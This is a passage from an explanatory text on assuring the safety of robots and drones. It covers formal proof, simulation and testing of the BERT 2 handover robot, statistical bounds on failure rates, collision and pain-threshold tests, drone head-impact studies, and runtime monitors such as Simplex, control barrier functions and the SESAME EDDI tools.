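|---|---|---|
| Proof | Above 99.999% | In the final model, a software crash is the only way the robot can fail to reach a decision. |
| Simulation | 80% | The leg can slip from the robot's hand, and the control software can crash. |
| Experiment | 88% | The sensors miss gentle pulls and sometimes lose track of the leg. |

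The researchers used the experiment's failure rates to tune both the simulator and the model, so the three final success rates were likely to agree closely. Their difference of only 0.2 percentage points is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The experiment alone shows that the robot misses the factory target, since the 95% interval for 88 successes in 100 is roughly 80% to 93%. Eight of the ten volunteers worked or studied in robotics, and people new to robots might do worse.

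The methods complemented one another on other requirements too. The simulated robot never came within 10 centimetres of the person, and the formal model contained no speeds or distances, so only the experiment could test the speed limit at that distance. In the experiment, the robot kept to the limit in all 90 runs that produced a result.

None of the three methods properly tested the most obvious safety rule, that the robot must not let go if the person is not ready. The volunteers were ready every time, and so was the person in the formal model. The simulator recorded 53 checks of the rule, the same as the number of times a sensor wrongly reported that a ready person was not ready. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous environments, recommends combining these methods. But in the BERT 2 study all three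 involved only cooperative people, so combining them could not show what happens with a distracted person.

### Measuring the gap

Engineers can measure the gap between simulation and reality by running the same task in both and comparing the failure rates. *AvoidBench* (2023) did this for drones that avoid obstacles, with 20 real trials on each of three courses. *FlightDiffusion* (2025) compared simulated and real flights for nine drone manoeuvres, including landing and flying through a tunnel, with 20 runs of each in both settings.

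| Source | Measure | Simulation | Real machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webster and colleagues | Robot drops the leg, before tuning | About 20% | 3% |
| Webster and colleagues | Handover succeeds, after tuning | 87.8% | 88% |
| *AvoidBench* | Drone avoids obstacles on courses of similar difficulty | Higher success rate on every course | Lower success rate on every course |
| *FlightDiffusion* | Mean success over nine manoeuvres | 62.8% | 61.7% |
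| Chambers and colleagues | Faults tried in both settings | 6 | 4 recurred |

A simulation can underestimate or overestimate how well the real robot performs. BERT 2's simulated grip was worse than its real one, which wasted some of the researchers' time but would not have led anyone to approve an unsafe robot. The simulator in *AvoidBench* was too optimistic, which is more dangerous, and so was the simulation of the debris-catching arm that Farrell and colleagues describe.

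A non-significant difference is too little evidence for *FlightDiffusion* to call its two success rates "statistically equivalent". The published figures imply a 95% interval for the difference from about 7 percentage points worse in simulation to 9 points better. An average over nine manoeuvres could also hide a simulator that overestimates success in landings and underestimates it in tunnels.

It is therefore better to measure the gap for each type of failure. The tuned BERT 2 simulator lost track of the leg slightly too often and missed slightly too few pulls, and these errors partly cancelled out in the overall success rate. But engineers can measure the gap only for failures common enough to occur in real tests. For a failure that happens once in a million hours, they would have to assume that the simulator is as accurate as it is for common ones.

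### The 3/n bound

Suppose 100 real tests, or 10,000 real flight hours, pass without a failure. The true failure rate is probably not zero, but it is unlikely to be above a certain limit.

Let λ be the drone's failure rate per hour. If the rate is constant and each hour is independent of the others, the chance of completing n hours without a failure is

(1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λn)

when λ is small. To find the 95% upper bound, set this chance to 0.05. Then λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so

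λ ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n per hour, a run of n hours without failure would happen less than 5% of the time. After 10,000 failure-free hours, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about one failure per 3,300 hours.

The same formula works for separate trials. BERT 2's gaze sensor made no errors in 98 handovers, so its error rate could still be as high as about 3%, although Webster and colleagues set it to zero in their model. The formula can't give a bound for the Safe-ROS tests without the number of runs, n.

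Supporting a claim of at most one failure per million hours takes about 3 million failure-free hours. A fleet of 100 drones, each flying 10 hours a day, would take more than eight years to log that many. A single failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

Simulated hours are much cheaper than real ones, but they count towards n only if the simulator produces each situation, and each failure, about as often as it happens in reality. Tests chosen by a search program can't be counted towards n, because the program picks unusually dangerous situations.

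### What breaks the calculation

A software update can introduce new faults, so strictly the count should start again with each version. If the maker of those 100 drones released an update every 30 days, each version would log only 30,000 hours. The best possible bound would then be one failure per 10,000 hours, a hundred times worse than the claim. Engineers can carry over some of the earlier hours if they can show, by a separate argument, that the update did not affect safety.

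The bound also applies only to the conditions in which the drones flew. Three million hours over farmland provide little evidence about the risk over a town with a helipad. If operators don't fly in high winds, their hours also provide little evidence about the risk in those conditions.

Flight hours are often not independent. If all 100 drones fly the same software over the same town, one unusual weather system or positioning fault could affect them all on the same day. In the extreme case, if conditions are identical for every drone throughout a day, 3,000 days of flying provide only 3,000 independent trials, not 3 million. The upper bound on the failure rate would then be one bad day in a thousand, and several drones might fail on that day.

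Rare conditions are hard to cover even in a very long test. Suppose that ice forms on the propellers in one flight hour in a thousand. Three million failure-free hours would include only about 3,000 icy ones, so the failure rate in ice could still be one per thousand hours. The average rate over a year might be acceptable even though people under the drone face a much higher risk in icy weather.

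### Whether testing can ever be enough

In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued that testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates expected of critical aircraft software. A common target is one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running day and night.

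Butler and Finelli also considered shortcuts. One is to find and fix faults during testing, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the curve. But the test would still have to be impractically long before the curve reached such low rates. Another is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and have the versions vote on the output. If each of two versions fails once in 1,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in a million hours. But programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. In an experiment in the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program and found that they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Measuring how often two versions fail together at such low rates would take the same enormous test engineers were trying to avoid.

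Engineers rarely have to rely on testing alone. They may also have proofs, simulations and a record of careful development, and Bayesian statistics can combine this earlier evidence with the test results. The method usually needs a complete *prior*, which states how likely every possible failure rate is before testing begins, but nobody can justify that much detail. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, developed by Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood and others, engineers state only the few beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits them.

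Suppose the earlier evidence makes engineers 90% confident that a drone fails no more than once in 10 million hours. They want to be 95% confident that it fails no more than once in a million. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly one in 10 million, and a 10% chance that it is just above one in a million. If n is the number of failure-free hours in millions, the confidence after testing is

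0.9e^(−0.1n) / (0.9e^(−0.1n) + 0.1e^(−n))

This reaches 95% when n is about 0.83, so the drone needs 830,000 failure-free hours instead of 3 million. The fleet of 100 could log them in 830 days instead of 3,000.

The saving depends heavily on the initial confidence. With 80% initial confidence, the test takes about 1.7 million hours. With 50%, it takes about 3.3 million, slightly longer than with no prior evidence, because the method uses worst-case assumptions for everything the engineers did not specify. With 95%, the test requires no hours, because the engineers have already assumed more than they set out to show.

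This reply makes it more practical to support a claim of one failure per million hours, but it does not overcome Butler and Finelli's objection at the failure rates required of aircraft. With the same 90% confidence and rates a thousand times lower, the test would still take 830 million hours.

The hardest part is justifying the 90%. Someone has to judge how likely it is that the model omitted something important, which a proof or a simulation cannot do by itself. BERT 2's first formal model gave a success rate above 99.999%, but the real robot then failed in 12 of 100 handovers.

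## Physical tests in the laboratory

If a delivery robot fails to detect a nurse and hits her leg, the harm depends on the force of the collision and on how much force a leg can take. Engineers cannot work out either from the robot's software, so they have to measure both.

### Impact and clamping

Testers let the robot hit an instrument that gives way like the part of the body at risk. COVR, an EU-funded project on robots that share space with people, published protocols for such tests. Its *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (measurement of peak pressure)* (2021) specifies a spring-mounted plate covered with a soft pad. A load cell behind the spring measures force, and a foil on the pad measures pressure. Testers change the spring and pad to imitate different parts of the body.

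A robot can hit a body part briefly, leaving it free to recoil, or clamp it against something such as a table. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, sets force and pressure limits for each region of the body. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 adopted these limits unchanged. For most regions, the impact limit is twice the clamping limit, because tissue tolerates more force for a short time. COVR applies the impact limit to the first half second of contact and the clamping limit after that.

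*ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (2022) points out that some contacts count as an impact if judged by duration, but as clamping if judged by whether the body part could recoil. For example, a robot might trap a hand against a table and back away after 0.3 seconds. The force limit for a hand is 280 newtons for an impact and 140 for clamping, so two competent assessors could disagree about whether the same robot is safe.

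### From a force limit to a speed limit

ISO/TS 15066 also has a formula for the highest speed at which a robot may hit someone. It treats the body's soft tissue as a spring of stiffness k between two masses, m_R for the robot and m_H for the body part. Zanella and colleagues derive it as follows:

1. When the tissue is most compressed, the robot and the body part are moving at the same speed.
2. By then, the energy of motion has fallen by ½μv², where v is the robot's speed before contact and μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H).
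3. The tissue has stored this energy, which equals F²/2k if the force is F.

Setting the two energies equal gives

v = F / √(μk)

Suppose a robot arm has 20 kilograms of moving parts and carries a 2-kilogram load. The specification counts half the moving parts plus the load, so m_R is 12 kilograms. It sets m_H for a forearm at 2 kilograms, which is more than a forearm weighs, because part of the upper arm moves too. The stiffness is 40,000 newtons per metre and the impact limit is 320 newtons. This makes μ about 1.71 kilograms, and

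v = 320 / √(1.71 × 40,000) ≈ 1.2 metres per second

If the robot traps the forearm against a table, the forearm cannot recoil. Zanella and colleagues recommend setting μ to the robot's full 12 kilograms in such cases. With the clamping limit of 160 newtons, the highest allowed speed falls to 0.23 metres per second.

The figure of 12 kilograms is an estimate. An arm's effective mass depends on its pose and the direction of the blow. If the true mass is greater, the calculated speed is too high.

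The specification covers industrial robots, but its formula gives a rough estimate of how hard the delivery robot could hit someone. Suppose the loaded cabinet weighs 100 kilograms and hits a standing person's lower leg. The specification counts the person's whole body mass, 75 kilograms, because a standing person cannot easily pull the leg away. With an impact limit of 260 newtons and a leg stiffness of 60,000 newtons per metre, the highest speed within the limit is 0.16 metres per second. At the robot's top speed of 1.2 metres per second, the force would be about 1,900 newtons, more than seven times the limit. A soft bumper would reduce the force, but the main protection with a robot this heavy has to be stopping before it touches anyone.

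Driving slowly would not protect a patient lying on the floor from the robot's weight. If four wheels share that weight equally, each presses down with about 245 newtons, well above the clamping limit for a forearm.

### The pain experiments

Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy volunteers until the pressure began to hurt. DGUV, the German accident insurers who paid for the work, summarized it in *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*. The volunteers were 18 to 66 years old, and 57 were men. Pain thresholds varied widely. On the pad of the index finger, the median was 58 newtons, but a tenth of the volunteers felt pain at 35 newtons or less.

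These results led to the pressure limits for clamping by fairly sharp edges. The force limits for blunt contact, including all those in the examples above, are estimates from earlier literature. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* describes them as preliminary.

To replace such estimates, Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, reported three further studies with groups of 11 to 41 volunteers. In the impact tests, a pendulum struck each volunteer at gradually increasing speeds until they said "stop". The volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds on headphones so they would not tense their muscles before a blow. Doctors ruled out testing the neck muscle because nerves that control vital functions run close to it.

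The researchers excluded anyone above working age, and doctors excluded people whose existing conditions might cause complications. These precautions were sensible, but they mean the results do not represent children, hospital patients or frail older people. DGUV warns that the Mainz results "cannot readily be transferred to sick people".

For healthy adults, a limit based on pain leaves a good margin before injury. The Mainz researchers counted 16 bruises in 12,047 measurements. The margin may be much smaller for a patient who takes blood thinners, and a patient with nerve damage might be injured before feeling pain.

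### Running a COVR test

COVR's protocol for clamping by a robot arm has these main steps:

1. List every situation in the risk assessment where the robot could trap part of someone's body, with every combination of tool and load.
2. Warm the robot up for an hour, install its final program, and switch off any protective measures that lack a safety rating.
3. Fit the spring and pad for the body part at risk, and fix the instrument to a support at least 20 times stiffer than the stiffest spring.
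4. Place the instrument where the contact would happen, facing the robot's direction of movement.
5. Run the robot into it at normal speed, three times.
6. Compare the highest force and pressure with the limits. The robot fails if any reading is too high.

Three runs of a physical test may be too few, because the readings can vary widely. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) used a certified instrument to measure a robot's clamping force against a limit of 140 newtons. The readings averaged 98 ± 44 newtons and depended on whether the robot hit the instrument squarely in the middle. The instrument had added foam, and the paper estimates that the force would have been about 117 ± 53 newtons without it.

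If 53 is the standard deviation and the readings are normally distributed, about a third would exceed the limit. The robot would still pass three runs in a row about 30% of the time. Some of the variation came from the measurement itself, so a failed run would not prove the robot was dangerous either.

*Validating Safety in Human–Robot Collaboration* reports that COVR's partners used the protocols in their own trials to find how fast a robot arm could safely move in different parts of its workspace. It also describes the validation of a mobile robot for shops. *Research and Development in Robotic Systems*, a page from the COVR partner Fraunhofer IFF, reports 60 funded experiments, some meant to "stress test" the protocols on specific uses.

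The delivery robot would need a test like COVR's *Test Mobile Platform for Collision with Fixed Object (Crush)* (2020), which covers wheeled robots that trap someone against an obstacle. The protocol applies to logistics and manufacturing, but a hospital could use the same method. It would be comparing the results with limits based on healthy adults.

### Drone impacts on the head

A falling drone can hit someone's head much faster than a delivery robot hits a leg. ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the FAA, ran impact tests with 16 drones and other objects weighing between 0.34 and 6 kilograms, including wooden blocks, a camera and a drone battery. *UAS Ground Collision Severity Evaluation 2017-2019* (Arterburn, Olivares and colleagues, 2021) describes more than 100 impacts on crash-test dummies and 41 on human cadavers.

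The FAA originally asked for a way to judge likely injuries from the energy that a drone transfers to a person. As ASSURE's *UAS Ground Collision Severity Evaluation Phase II* explains, energy transfer is difficult to quantify, so the researchers measured the movement of the head instead. One measure was peak acceleration, in multiples of gravity (g). Another was the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), which the car industry uses:

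HIC = maximum of (duration in seconds) × (average acceleration in g)^2.5

The maximum is taken over all intervals of up to 15 milliseconds. An average acceleration of 200 g for 1 millisecond gives about 566, which is below the car industry's limit of 700, but 100 g for 10 milliseconds gives 1,000.

Energy before impact predicted injury poorly. A wooden block carrying 34 joules gave a dummy's head a peak acceleration of about 384 g, more than the 237 g that the researchers linked to a 30% chance of a skull fracture. The eBee+, a light fixed-wing drone, carried up to about 207 joules in the dummy tests, six times as much as the block. Yet Arterburn and colleagues concluded that it had a very low risk of causing head or neck injuries at any speed it could reach. A flexible drone bends or breaks on impact, which spreads the blow over a longer time.

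Even the car industry's measure, the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), predicted too many injuries. It gave five of the 33 drone impacts on cadavers a more than 85% chance each of fracturing the skull, but only one impact caused a fracture, when a DJI Phantom 3 quadcopter hit a forehead at about 22 metres per second. The researchers also found that an American military test-range group's older estimates of the risk of death were far too high for flexible drones.

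One fracture in 33 impacts is too little data for a precise estimate of the fracture rate. If the impacts were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.1% to 16%, but the researchers hit only four bodies, several times each, so the uncertainty is probably greater. Concussion also cannot be diagnosed in cadavers, because doctors rely partly on speech and movement. By measures from American football and the car industry, most of the impacts would probably have caused a concussion.

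In four matched impacts, the dummies' heads accelerated 40% less on average than the cadavers' heads. A dummy test could therefore underestimate the impact while HIC overestimates the injury, and the two errors may not cancel out.

Small changes in aim also affected the force of the impact. Tilting a Phantom 3 by 9 degrees and moving it 5 centimetres off target reduced the head's acceleration by 73%. A low reading in a single test may therefore mean only that the drone struck a glancing blow.

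### Parachutes and propeller guards

A parachute greatly reduces the energy of an impact because energy depends on the square of speed. A 4-kilogram drone has 800 joules of kinetic energy when falling at 20 metres per second, but only 50 if a parachute slows it to 5 metres per second. Arterburn and colleagues tested a DJI Inspire 2, which weighs slightly more than 4 kilograms, at the speed it would reach under a parachute. They tried only one type of parachute and note that effectiveness depends heavily on both the parachute and the drone. Their results also apply only if the parachute has opened, and a drone near a rooftop may not have enough height for that.

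Blade guards are meant to prevent cuts, which head acceleration does not measure. ASSURE's first report on ground collisions, which Mississippi State University announced in 2017, called for guards on drones that fly over people because of this risk. In the later tests, a small quadcopter in a protective cage was one of two models that Arterburn and colleagues considered suitable for such flights. It was also the lightest drone they tested, at about a third of a kilogram, so its good results are little evidence of the cage's effect.

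A part that comes loose can be more dangerous than the whole drone. Batteries and cameras are dense and meet less air resistance, so they fall faster and deform less on impact. Fixed-wing drones with a propeller at the nose had at least three times the injury potential of those with one at the back.

### Detecting people

All these tests cover what happens after the robot has failed to avoid someone. To test whether it detects people in time, engineers put a dummy or another target in its path and record where it stops. COVR's *Test Mobile Platform to Maintain a Separation Distance* (2021) describes such a test for automated farm machines, which checks that the machine never exceeds its permitted stopping distance.

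Results can change sharply with the target's size and position. In 2019 the American Automobile Association tested four cars with automatic pedestrian braking, in daylight at 20 miles per hour. The cars hit an adult dummy crossing the road in 60% of runs, and a child dummy that darted out between parked cars in 89%. Cars have improved since then, but the comparison shows that a test with only adults in plain view could be very misleading. These percentages are collision rates. A car can detect a child and still brake too late, so testers would also need to record the detector's output to find its miss rate.

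A hospital test would have to vary the patient's posture (standing, sitting or lying), the lighting and the degree of obstruction. Three levels of each make 27 combinations, and including glass doors would add more. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% in every combination, testers would need about 300 runs without a miss in each, or 8,100 altogether. If they made only 300 runs in total, about 11 per combination, and recorded no misses, the miss rate in any one combination, such as partly obstructed patients lying in dim light, could still be as high as 24% at the same confidence level.

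### The debris-catching arm

A laboratory test can expose a mistake in the requirements, as it did for a robot arm designed to catch space debris. *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) describes an arm that was meant to grip a spent rocket motor with a force of 180 newtons and pull it between 0.3 and 0.5 metres. The team wrote monitors to check eight of their requirements against recorded data, first from a simulator and then from a real arm in a laboratory.

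The simulated arm met both the grip and the pulling requirements, but the real arm at first met neither. Its built-in safety mode stopped the pull before it reached 0.3 metres. Its gripper could produce at most 180 newtons and did not always reach that. The researchers' proofs about the software that chooses where to grip did not cover the gripper's strength.

They then relaxed the requirements to a pull of at least 0.2 metres and a grip of 100 to 180 newtons, which the real arm met. Changing a requirement to suit the hardware is reasonable if the new one is still safe, and the researchers chose the new grip range through experiments. When they deliberately reduced the grip to 40 newtons, the motor slipped out of the gripper and the monitors reported the violation. This shows that 40 newtons is too weak, but a mission would still need evidence that 100 newtons is enough for heavier or faster-moving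 debris.

The two grip measurements were not quite comparable either, because the simulator had force sensors in the fingertips, whereas the real gripper estimated its force from its motor current.

### From the laboratory to the ward

A pass on a COVR test applies to one combination of tool, load, position, speed and safety settings. The protocol requires a new validation after any change to the robot's program.

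The instrument also cannot fall over, because testers fix it to a rigid support. A robot could therefore pass every force test and still injure a patient with a walking frame, who could lose their balance after a push too gentle to hurt and break a hip in the fall.

Laboratory tests can also be harsher than real accidents. Arterburn and colleagues looked for the most damaging angles of impact, which they say are extremely hard to achieve even in a laboratory. But they used a dummy the size of an average man, whereas a drone over a street might hit a child or make a cyclist swerve into traffic.

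Before relying on a laboratory result, engineers have to check each condition that the laboratory kept fixed. They can repeat the delivery robot's braking test with a full cabinet on the ward's freshly mopped floor. They cannot ethically repeat the pain experiments on frail patients, so the hospital has to depend on the robot stopping before it reaches them.

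## Monitors that check the robot while it operates

Frail patients depend on a hospital delivery robot to stop in time, even in conditions that no engineer tested. A runtime monitor adds protection because it checks the robot during the journey and only has to assess the current situation, whereas testers have to anticipate every situation. An alarm is of little use unless the robot can still do something safe, so engineers need to design the monitor and the robot's response together.

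### A simple backup for a complex controller

Run-time assurance uses four parts. A complex controller normally runs the robot and may include learned software that nobody can fully verify. A backup controller does much less but is simple enough to verify. A monitor checks for signs of danger, and a switch determines which controller's commands reach the motors.

According to *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, Seto and colleagues first proposed the idea in 1998 as the "Simplex architecture". The computer scientist Lui Sha later summed it up as "using simplicity to control complexity". The Safe-ROS robot follows this pattern, with navigation software as the complex controller and a command that sets the speed to zero as the backup.

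The complex controller can also be a person. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) gives the example of a system on US Air Force F-16s. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, an autopilot takes over from the pilot, steers the aircraft away and then returns control.

### When to switch

Switching at the edge of the safe region is usually too late. Suppose a drone must not cross a boundary because there is a crowd on the other side. It flies straight at the boundary at 15 metres per second. The backup brakes at 3 metres per second squared, and braking starts half a second after the alarm. By the stopping formula from the Safe-ROS example, the drone needs

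15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 3) = 7.5 + 37.5 = 45 metres

At 20 metres from the boundary, the drone is still on the permitted side, but the backup can no longer stop it from crossing. If the monitor raised the alarm at that point, the drone would cross at about 12 metres per second.

Engineers therefore have to find the states from which the backup can keep the machine safe, which are only some of the currently safe states. The switch must allow for the delay and happen while the drone is still in one of these recoverable states. The complex controller still controls the drone during the delay, so engineers should assume that it will take the worst action it can. If it accelerates the drone at 3 metres per second squared for that half second, the distance needed rises to about 53 metres.

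The right distance depends on the backup and the drone's speed. If a tailwind reduces the drone's braking to 2 metres per second squared, the worst-case distance becomes 76 metres. For a drone approaching at 5 metres per second in still air, it is 10 metres. A fixed limit of 76 metres would often interrupt slow flights unnecessarily, and one of 10 metres would be too short at full speed.

### The aviation standard

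ASTM, a standards organisation, published F3269, its standard for run-time assurance, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The standard is mainly for drones. It uses two limits, the "predefined bounds", which the aircraft must never exceed, and a "trigger threshold" inside them. In the example, the bound is the edge of the crowd's area and the threshold is at least 53 metres before it.

| What the drone does | What follows under F3269 |
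|---|---|
| It stays within the threshold. | The complex controller keeps command. |
| It passes the threshold and the backup brings it back. | The complex controller can resume. |
| It passes the threshold and the backup holds it short of the bound. | The backup keeps command, and the flight is still safe. |
| It passes the bound. | The run-time assurance system has failed. |

The standard also requires an "input manager", which checks data before the monitor uses it. A compass reading of 400 degrees is plainly invalid, but catching an incorrect reading of 90 degrees from a drone flying due south requires comparing it with other sensors.

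Designers must measure every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. They should also prevent rapid switching between controllers and set an acceptable rate of false alarms, for which ASTM gives no figure.

Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor, switch and backup must meet the level of assurance that the complex controller would have needed. This is practical only because these parts are simpler. The drone may operate only where a working monitor and a suitable backup are both available. A drone whose only backup is landing therefore may not fly over a packed street with nowhere to land, however good its monitor is.

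ASTM intends the design to let manufacturers update the complex controller with few changes to the original approval. This would ease one of the main problems with testing, which is that an update can restart the count of failure-free hours. But the complex controller's quality still matters. Suppose it wrongly heads for the boundary once in 1,000 hours, and the backup fails on one in 1,000 of those occasions. The drone then crosses the boundary once in a million hours. If an update makes the error happen every 10 hours, the drone crosses once in 10,000 hours with the same backup. ASTM advises against using run-time assurance to make up for a poor complex controller.

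### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* lets engineers correct the complex controller's commands instead of replacing them. They choose a function h(x) of the machine's state x that is zero or more when the state is safe and negative when it is not. The software then permits only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. As h approaches zero, it may fall only more and more slowly. The condition implies that h at time t is at least h(0)e^(−αt), so a machine that starts safe stays safe.

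For a machine whose motion follows dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, the condition becomes

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

Many times a second, the software finds the permitted command closest to the one the complex controller requested. When the robot is far from danger, this is usually the requested command itself.

In the simplest version for the drone, h is the distance d to the boundary and the command is the speed v towards it, so the condition becomes v ≤ αd. With α at 0.2 per second, the drone may fly at up to 15 metres per second until it is 75 metres away, 10 when it is 50 metres away, and 2 when it is 10 metres away. Following this limit requires braking at no more than 3 metres per second squared, which is the drone's maximum.

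With α at 0.5, the drone could keep its full speed until it was 30 metres away, but would then have to brake at 7.5 metres per second squared. It cannot brake that hard, so the safety guarantee would not hold. Engineers can avoid this by including the braking distance in h, for example with h = d − v²/(2a), where a is the deceleration the drone can achieve. They must still allow for delays and wind, because the guarantee covers only what the model includes.

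### A distance rule in a simulated warehouse

The simplest monitors check live data against a written rule. *Runtime Verification of the ARIAC competition* (Ferrando, Kootbally and colleagues) added such a monitor to a robotics contest run by the US standards institute NIST. Teams in the 2020 contest programmed a simulated overhead robot to collect parts in a warehouse where simulated people also worked. A robot could hit someone and still get the highest score, because the score covered the finished order, not how the robot moved.

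The monitor's rule was that the distance between robot and person must always be at least

d_min = k_H(t₁ + t₂) + k_R t₁ + B + δ

This comes from ISO/TS 15066, the specification that also contains the contact limits. The person moves at speed k_H and the robot at k_R. The sensing system takes t₁ to react, and the robot then takes t₂ to stop. B is the robot's braking distance, and δ is an extra margin for how far someone might reach in before the sensors respond. The researchers set t₁ to 1 second, t₂ to 1.5 seconds, B to zero and δ to 2.6 metres. For a person walking at 1.2 metres per second and a robot moving at 1, the minimum distance is

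1.2 × 2.5 + 1 × 1 + 0 + 2.6 = 6.6 metres

The zero for B looks wrong because a robot that slows steadily from 1 metre per second to rest over 1.5 seconds travels another 0.75 metres. Including that distance would raise the minimum to 7.35 metres. The large margin δ may hide the mistake in practice, but a monitor applies its numbers without checking whether they are correct.

The monitor received the positions and speeds 100 times a second, so a robot and a person approaching each other at a combined speed of 2.2 metres per second would come only about 2 centimetres closer between checks. The monitor did not need access to the teams' code, which helps when a hospital buys a robot whose manufacturer keeps its software secret. But the positions came from the simulator, so the study did not test whether a real sensor could have measured them. When the robot was about to hit someone, the monitor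 logged an error but did not stop the robot.

*Toward safe separation distance monitoring from RGB-D sensors in human-robot interaction* (2018) describes a system closer to a working safeguard. A depth camera tracked a person near Nao, a small humanoid robot. The robot slowed when the person's wrist came within 41 centimetres of its hand, stopped at 26 centimetres, and resumed once the wrist moved away.

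Monitors can also block a command before the robot acts on it. Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, tried this on a simulated wheeled robot with an arm. Separate programs drove the wheels and the arm, and neither had the full state of the robot. The monitor enforced three rules:

- The robot may start a journey only with its arm folded or in a compact carrying position.
- It must reject new arm movements during a journey.
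- It must reject new requests to open the gripper during a journey.

In one test, the robot was two metres into a five-metre journey with a box when it received a request to open its gripper. It dropped the box when run without the monitor, but kept hold of it and drove on when the monitor was running.

The arm can still unfold during a journey without breaking any of the three rules. If it accepts a movement command just before the journey begins, its joints are still in the folded position when the monitor checks them, so the journey can start and the arm unfolds on the way. A fourth rule, that no arm movement may be in progress when a journey starts, would prevent this. Engineers could use a model checker to look for such sequences of events.

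### Failing parts, unfamiliar images and risky situations

SESAME, an EU-funded project on teams of robots, used monitors to detect problems that a distance rule cannot, such as a battery about to fail or camera images that have become unreliable. It combined these monitors in an *Executable Digital Dependability Identity* (EDDI), a machine-readable package of a robot's safety and security models. Engineers build the models during design, and the robot runs them during operation to diagnose faults and select responses. *Multi-Partner Project* (Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues, 2025) describes the main monitors and a test of them on three drones.

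**SafeDrones** estimates the probability that a drone will fail, using data on parts such as its battery, processor and rotors. It starts from a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the faults that could cause it. If any one of several independent faults would bring the drone down, the overall probability is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

With illustrative probabilities of 5% for the battery, 1% for the processor and 2% for the rotors, this is about 7.8%.

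Some six-rotor drones can fly on five, so their risk of crashing depends on how many rotors have already stopped. SafeDrones handles this with a Markov model, which lists the drone's possible states and the rates at which it moves between them. Suppose each rotor fails at a rate of 1% per hour and the drone crashes when it loses a second one. At take-off, the chance of a crash from this cause within an hour is about 0.15%. Once one rotor has stopped, the chance of a crash in the next hour is about 4.9%. The monitor can therefore raise its estimate more than thirtyfold in mid-flight, whereas a fixed probability calculated before take-off would not reflect the failure.

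**SafeML** measures the statistical distance between recent camera images and the images used to train the drone's detector. A large distance is a reason to trust the detector less. The SESAME Project's *D4.1 Safety Analysis Concept and Methodology for EDDI development* (2021) illustrates SafeML with distances between cumulative distributions. For example, if 10% of the training images are darker than a certain level but 80% of the recent ones are, the largest gap between the two distributions is at least 0.7. A related tool, DeepKnowledge, examines activity inside the neural network instead.

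Unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign that an image will be misread. The fallen patient's arm covers few pixels in an otherwise ordinary picture of a corridor, so it would barely change the statistics. SafeML also needs a group of images. Collecting 30 images at 10 per second, for example, would take three seconds, during which the delivery robot can travel 3.6 metres.

**SINADRA** estimates the risk in the present situation with a Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain causes and effects influence one another. In a search for survivors, its estimate takes into account how serious it would be to have missed someone. Suppose the detector misses 30% of people and reports nobody in two areas. If the chance that someone was there was 2% in open fields and 40% beside a collapsed house, it is now about 0.6% in the fields and 17% beside the house. The drone should probably search beside the house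 again and leave the fields.

### From monitors to a decision

The monitors' outputs can conflict and use different scales. SESAME uses conditional safety certificates, or *ConSerts*, to combine them. Each certificate contains a guarantee and the conditions under which it holds, and one certificate's guarantee can be a condition of another.

For navigation, the best guarantee is an error below 0.5 metres. The limit rises to 0.75 metres with help from other drones and 1 metre with a camera. Satellite positioning can support a guarantee only if the signal is good and the security monitor has found no attack. Camera positioning requires a healthy camera and an acceptable SafeML result. SafeDrones separately rates reliability as high, medium or low.

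The drone's top certificate combines these ratings to determine whether the drone continues (possibly with extra tasks), holds position, returns to base or lands. If no better guarantee applies, the drone makes an emergency landing or returns to base by default. A drone that loses its satellite signal might continue with help from a neighbouring drone, but return to base if its battery were also unreliable. Another program then works out whether the remaining drones can finish the mission.

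With five levels of navigation and three of reliability, this approach has only 15 combinations, so engineers can check the chosen action for each one before take-off. The difficult part is choosing the thresholds that turn a continuous estimate, such as a failure probability, into a rating or an action.

### The three-drone experiment

Nikolaou and colleagues installed the monitors on three DJI Matrice 300 drones in a search-and-rescue exercise that combined simulation with field flights. They compared the system with and without SESAME's technologies in three scenarios.

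In the first, one drone's battery overheated, and its charge fell from 80% to 40% at 250 seconds. The mission was due to end at about 510 seconds. Without SESAME, the drone returned to base at once for a battery replacement, for which the researchers allowed 60 seconds. With SESAME, it kept flying and completed the mission. Its estimated probability of failure reached 0.9, the threshold for an emergency landing, at about 510 seconds, when the mission was already complete. The researchers report availability of about 91% with SESAME and 80% without.

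In the second scenario, the drone had to detect people on the ground. At high altitude, the uncertainty from SafeML, DeepKnowledge and SINADRA exceeded the 90% limit, so the drone descended. Uncertainty then fell to about 75%, and reported detection accuracy rose to 99.8%.

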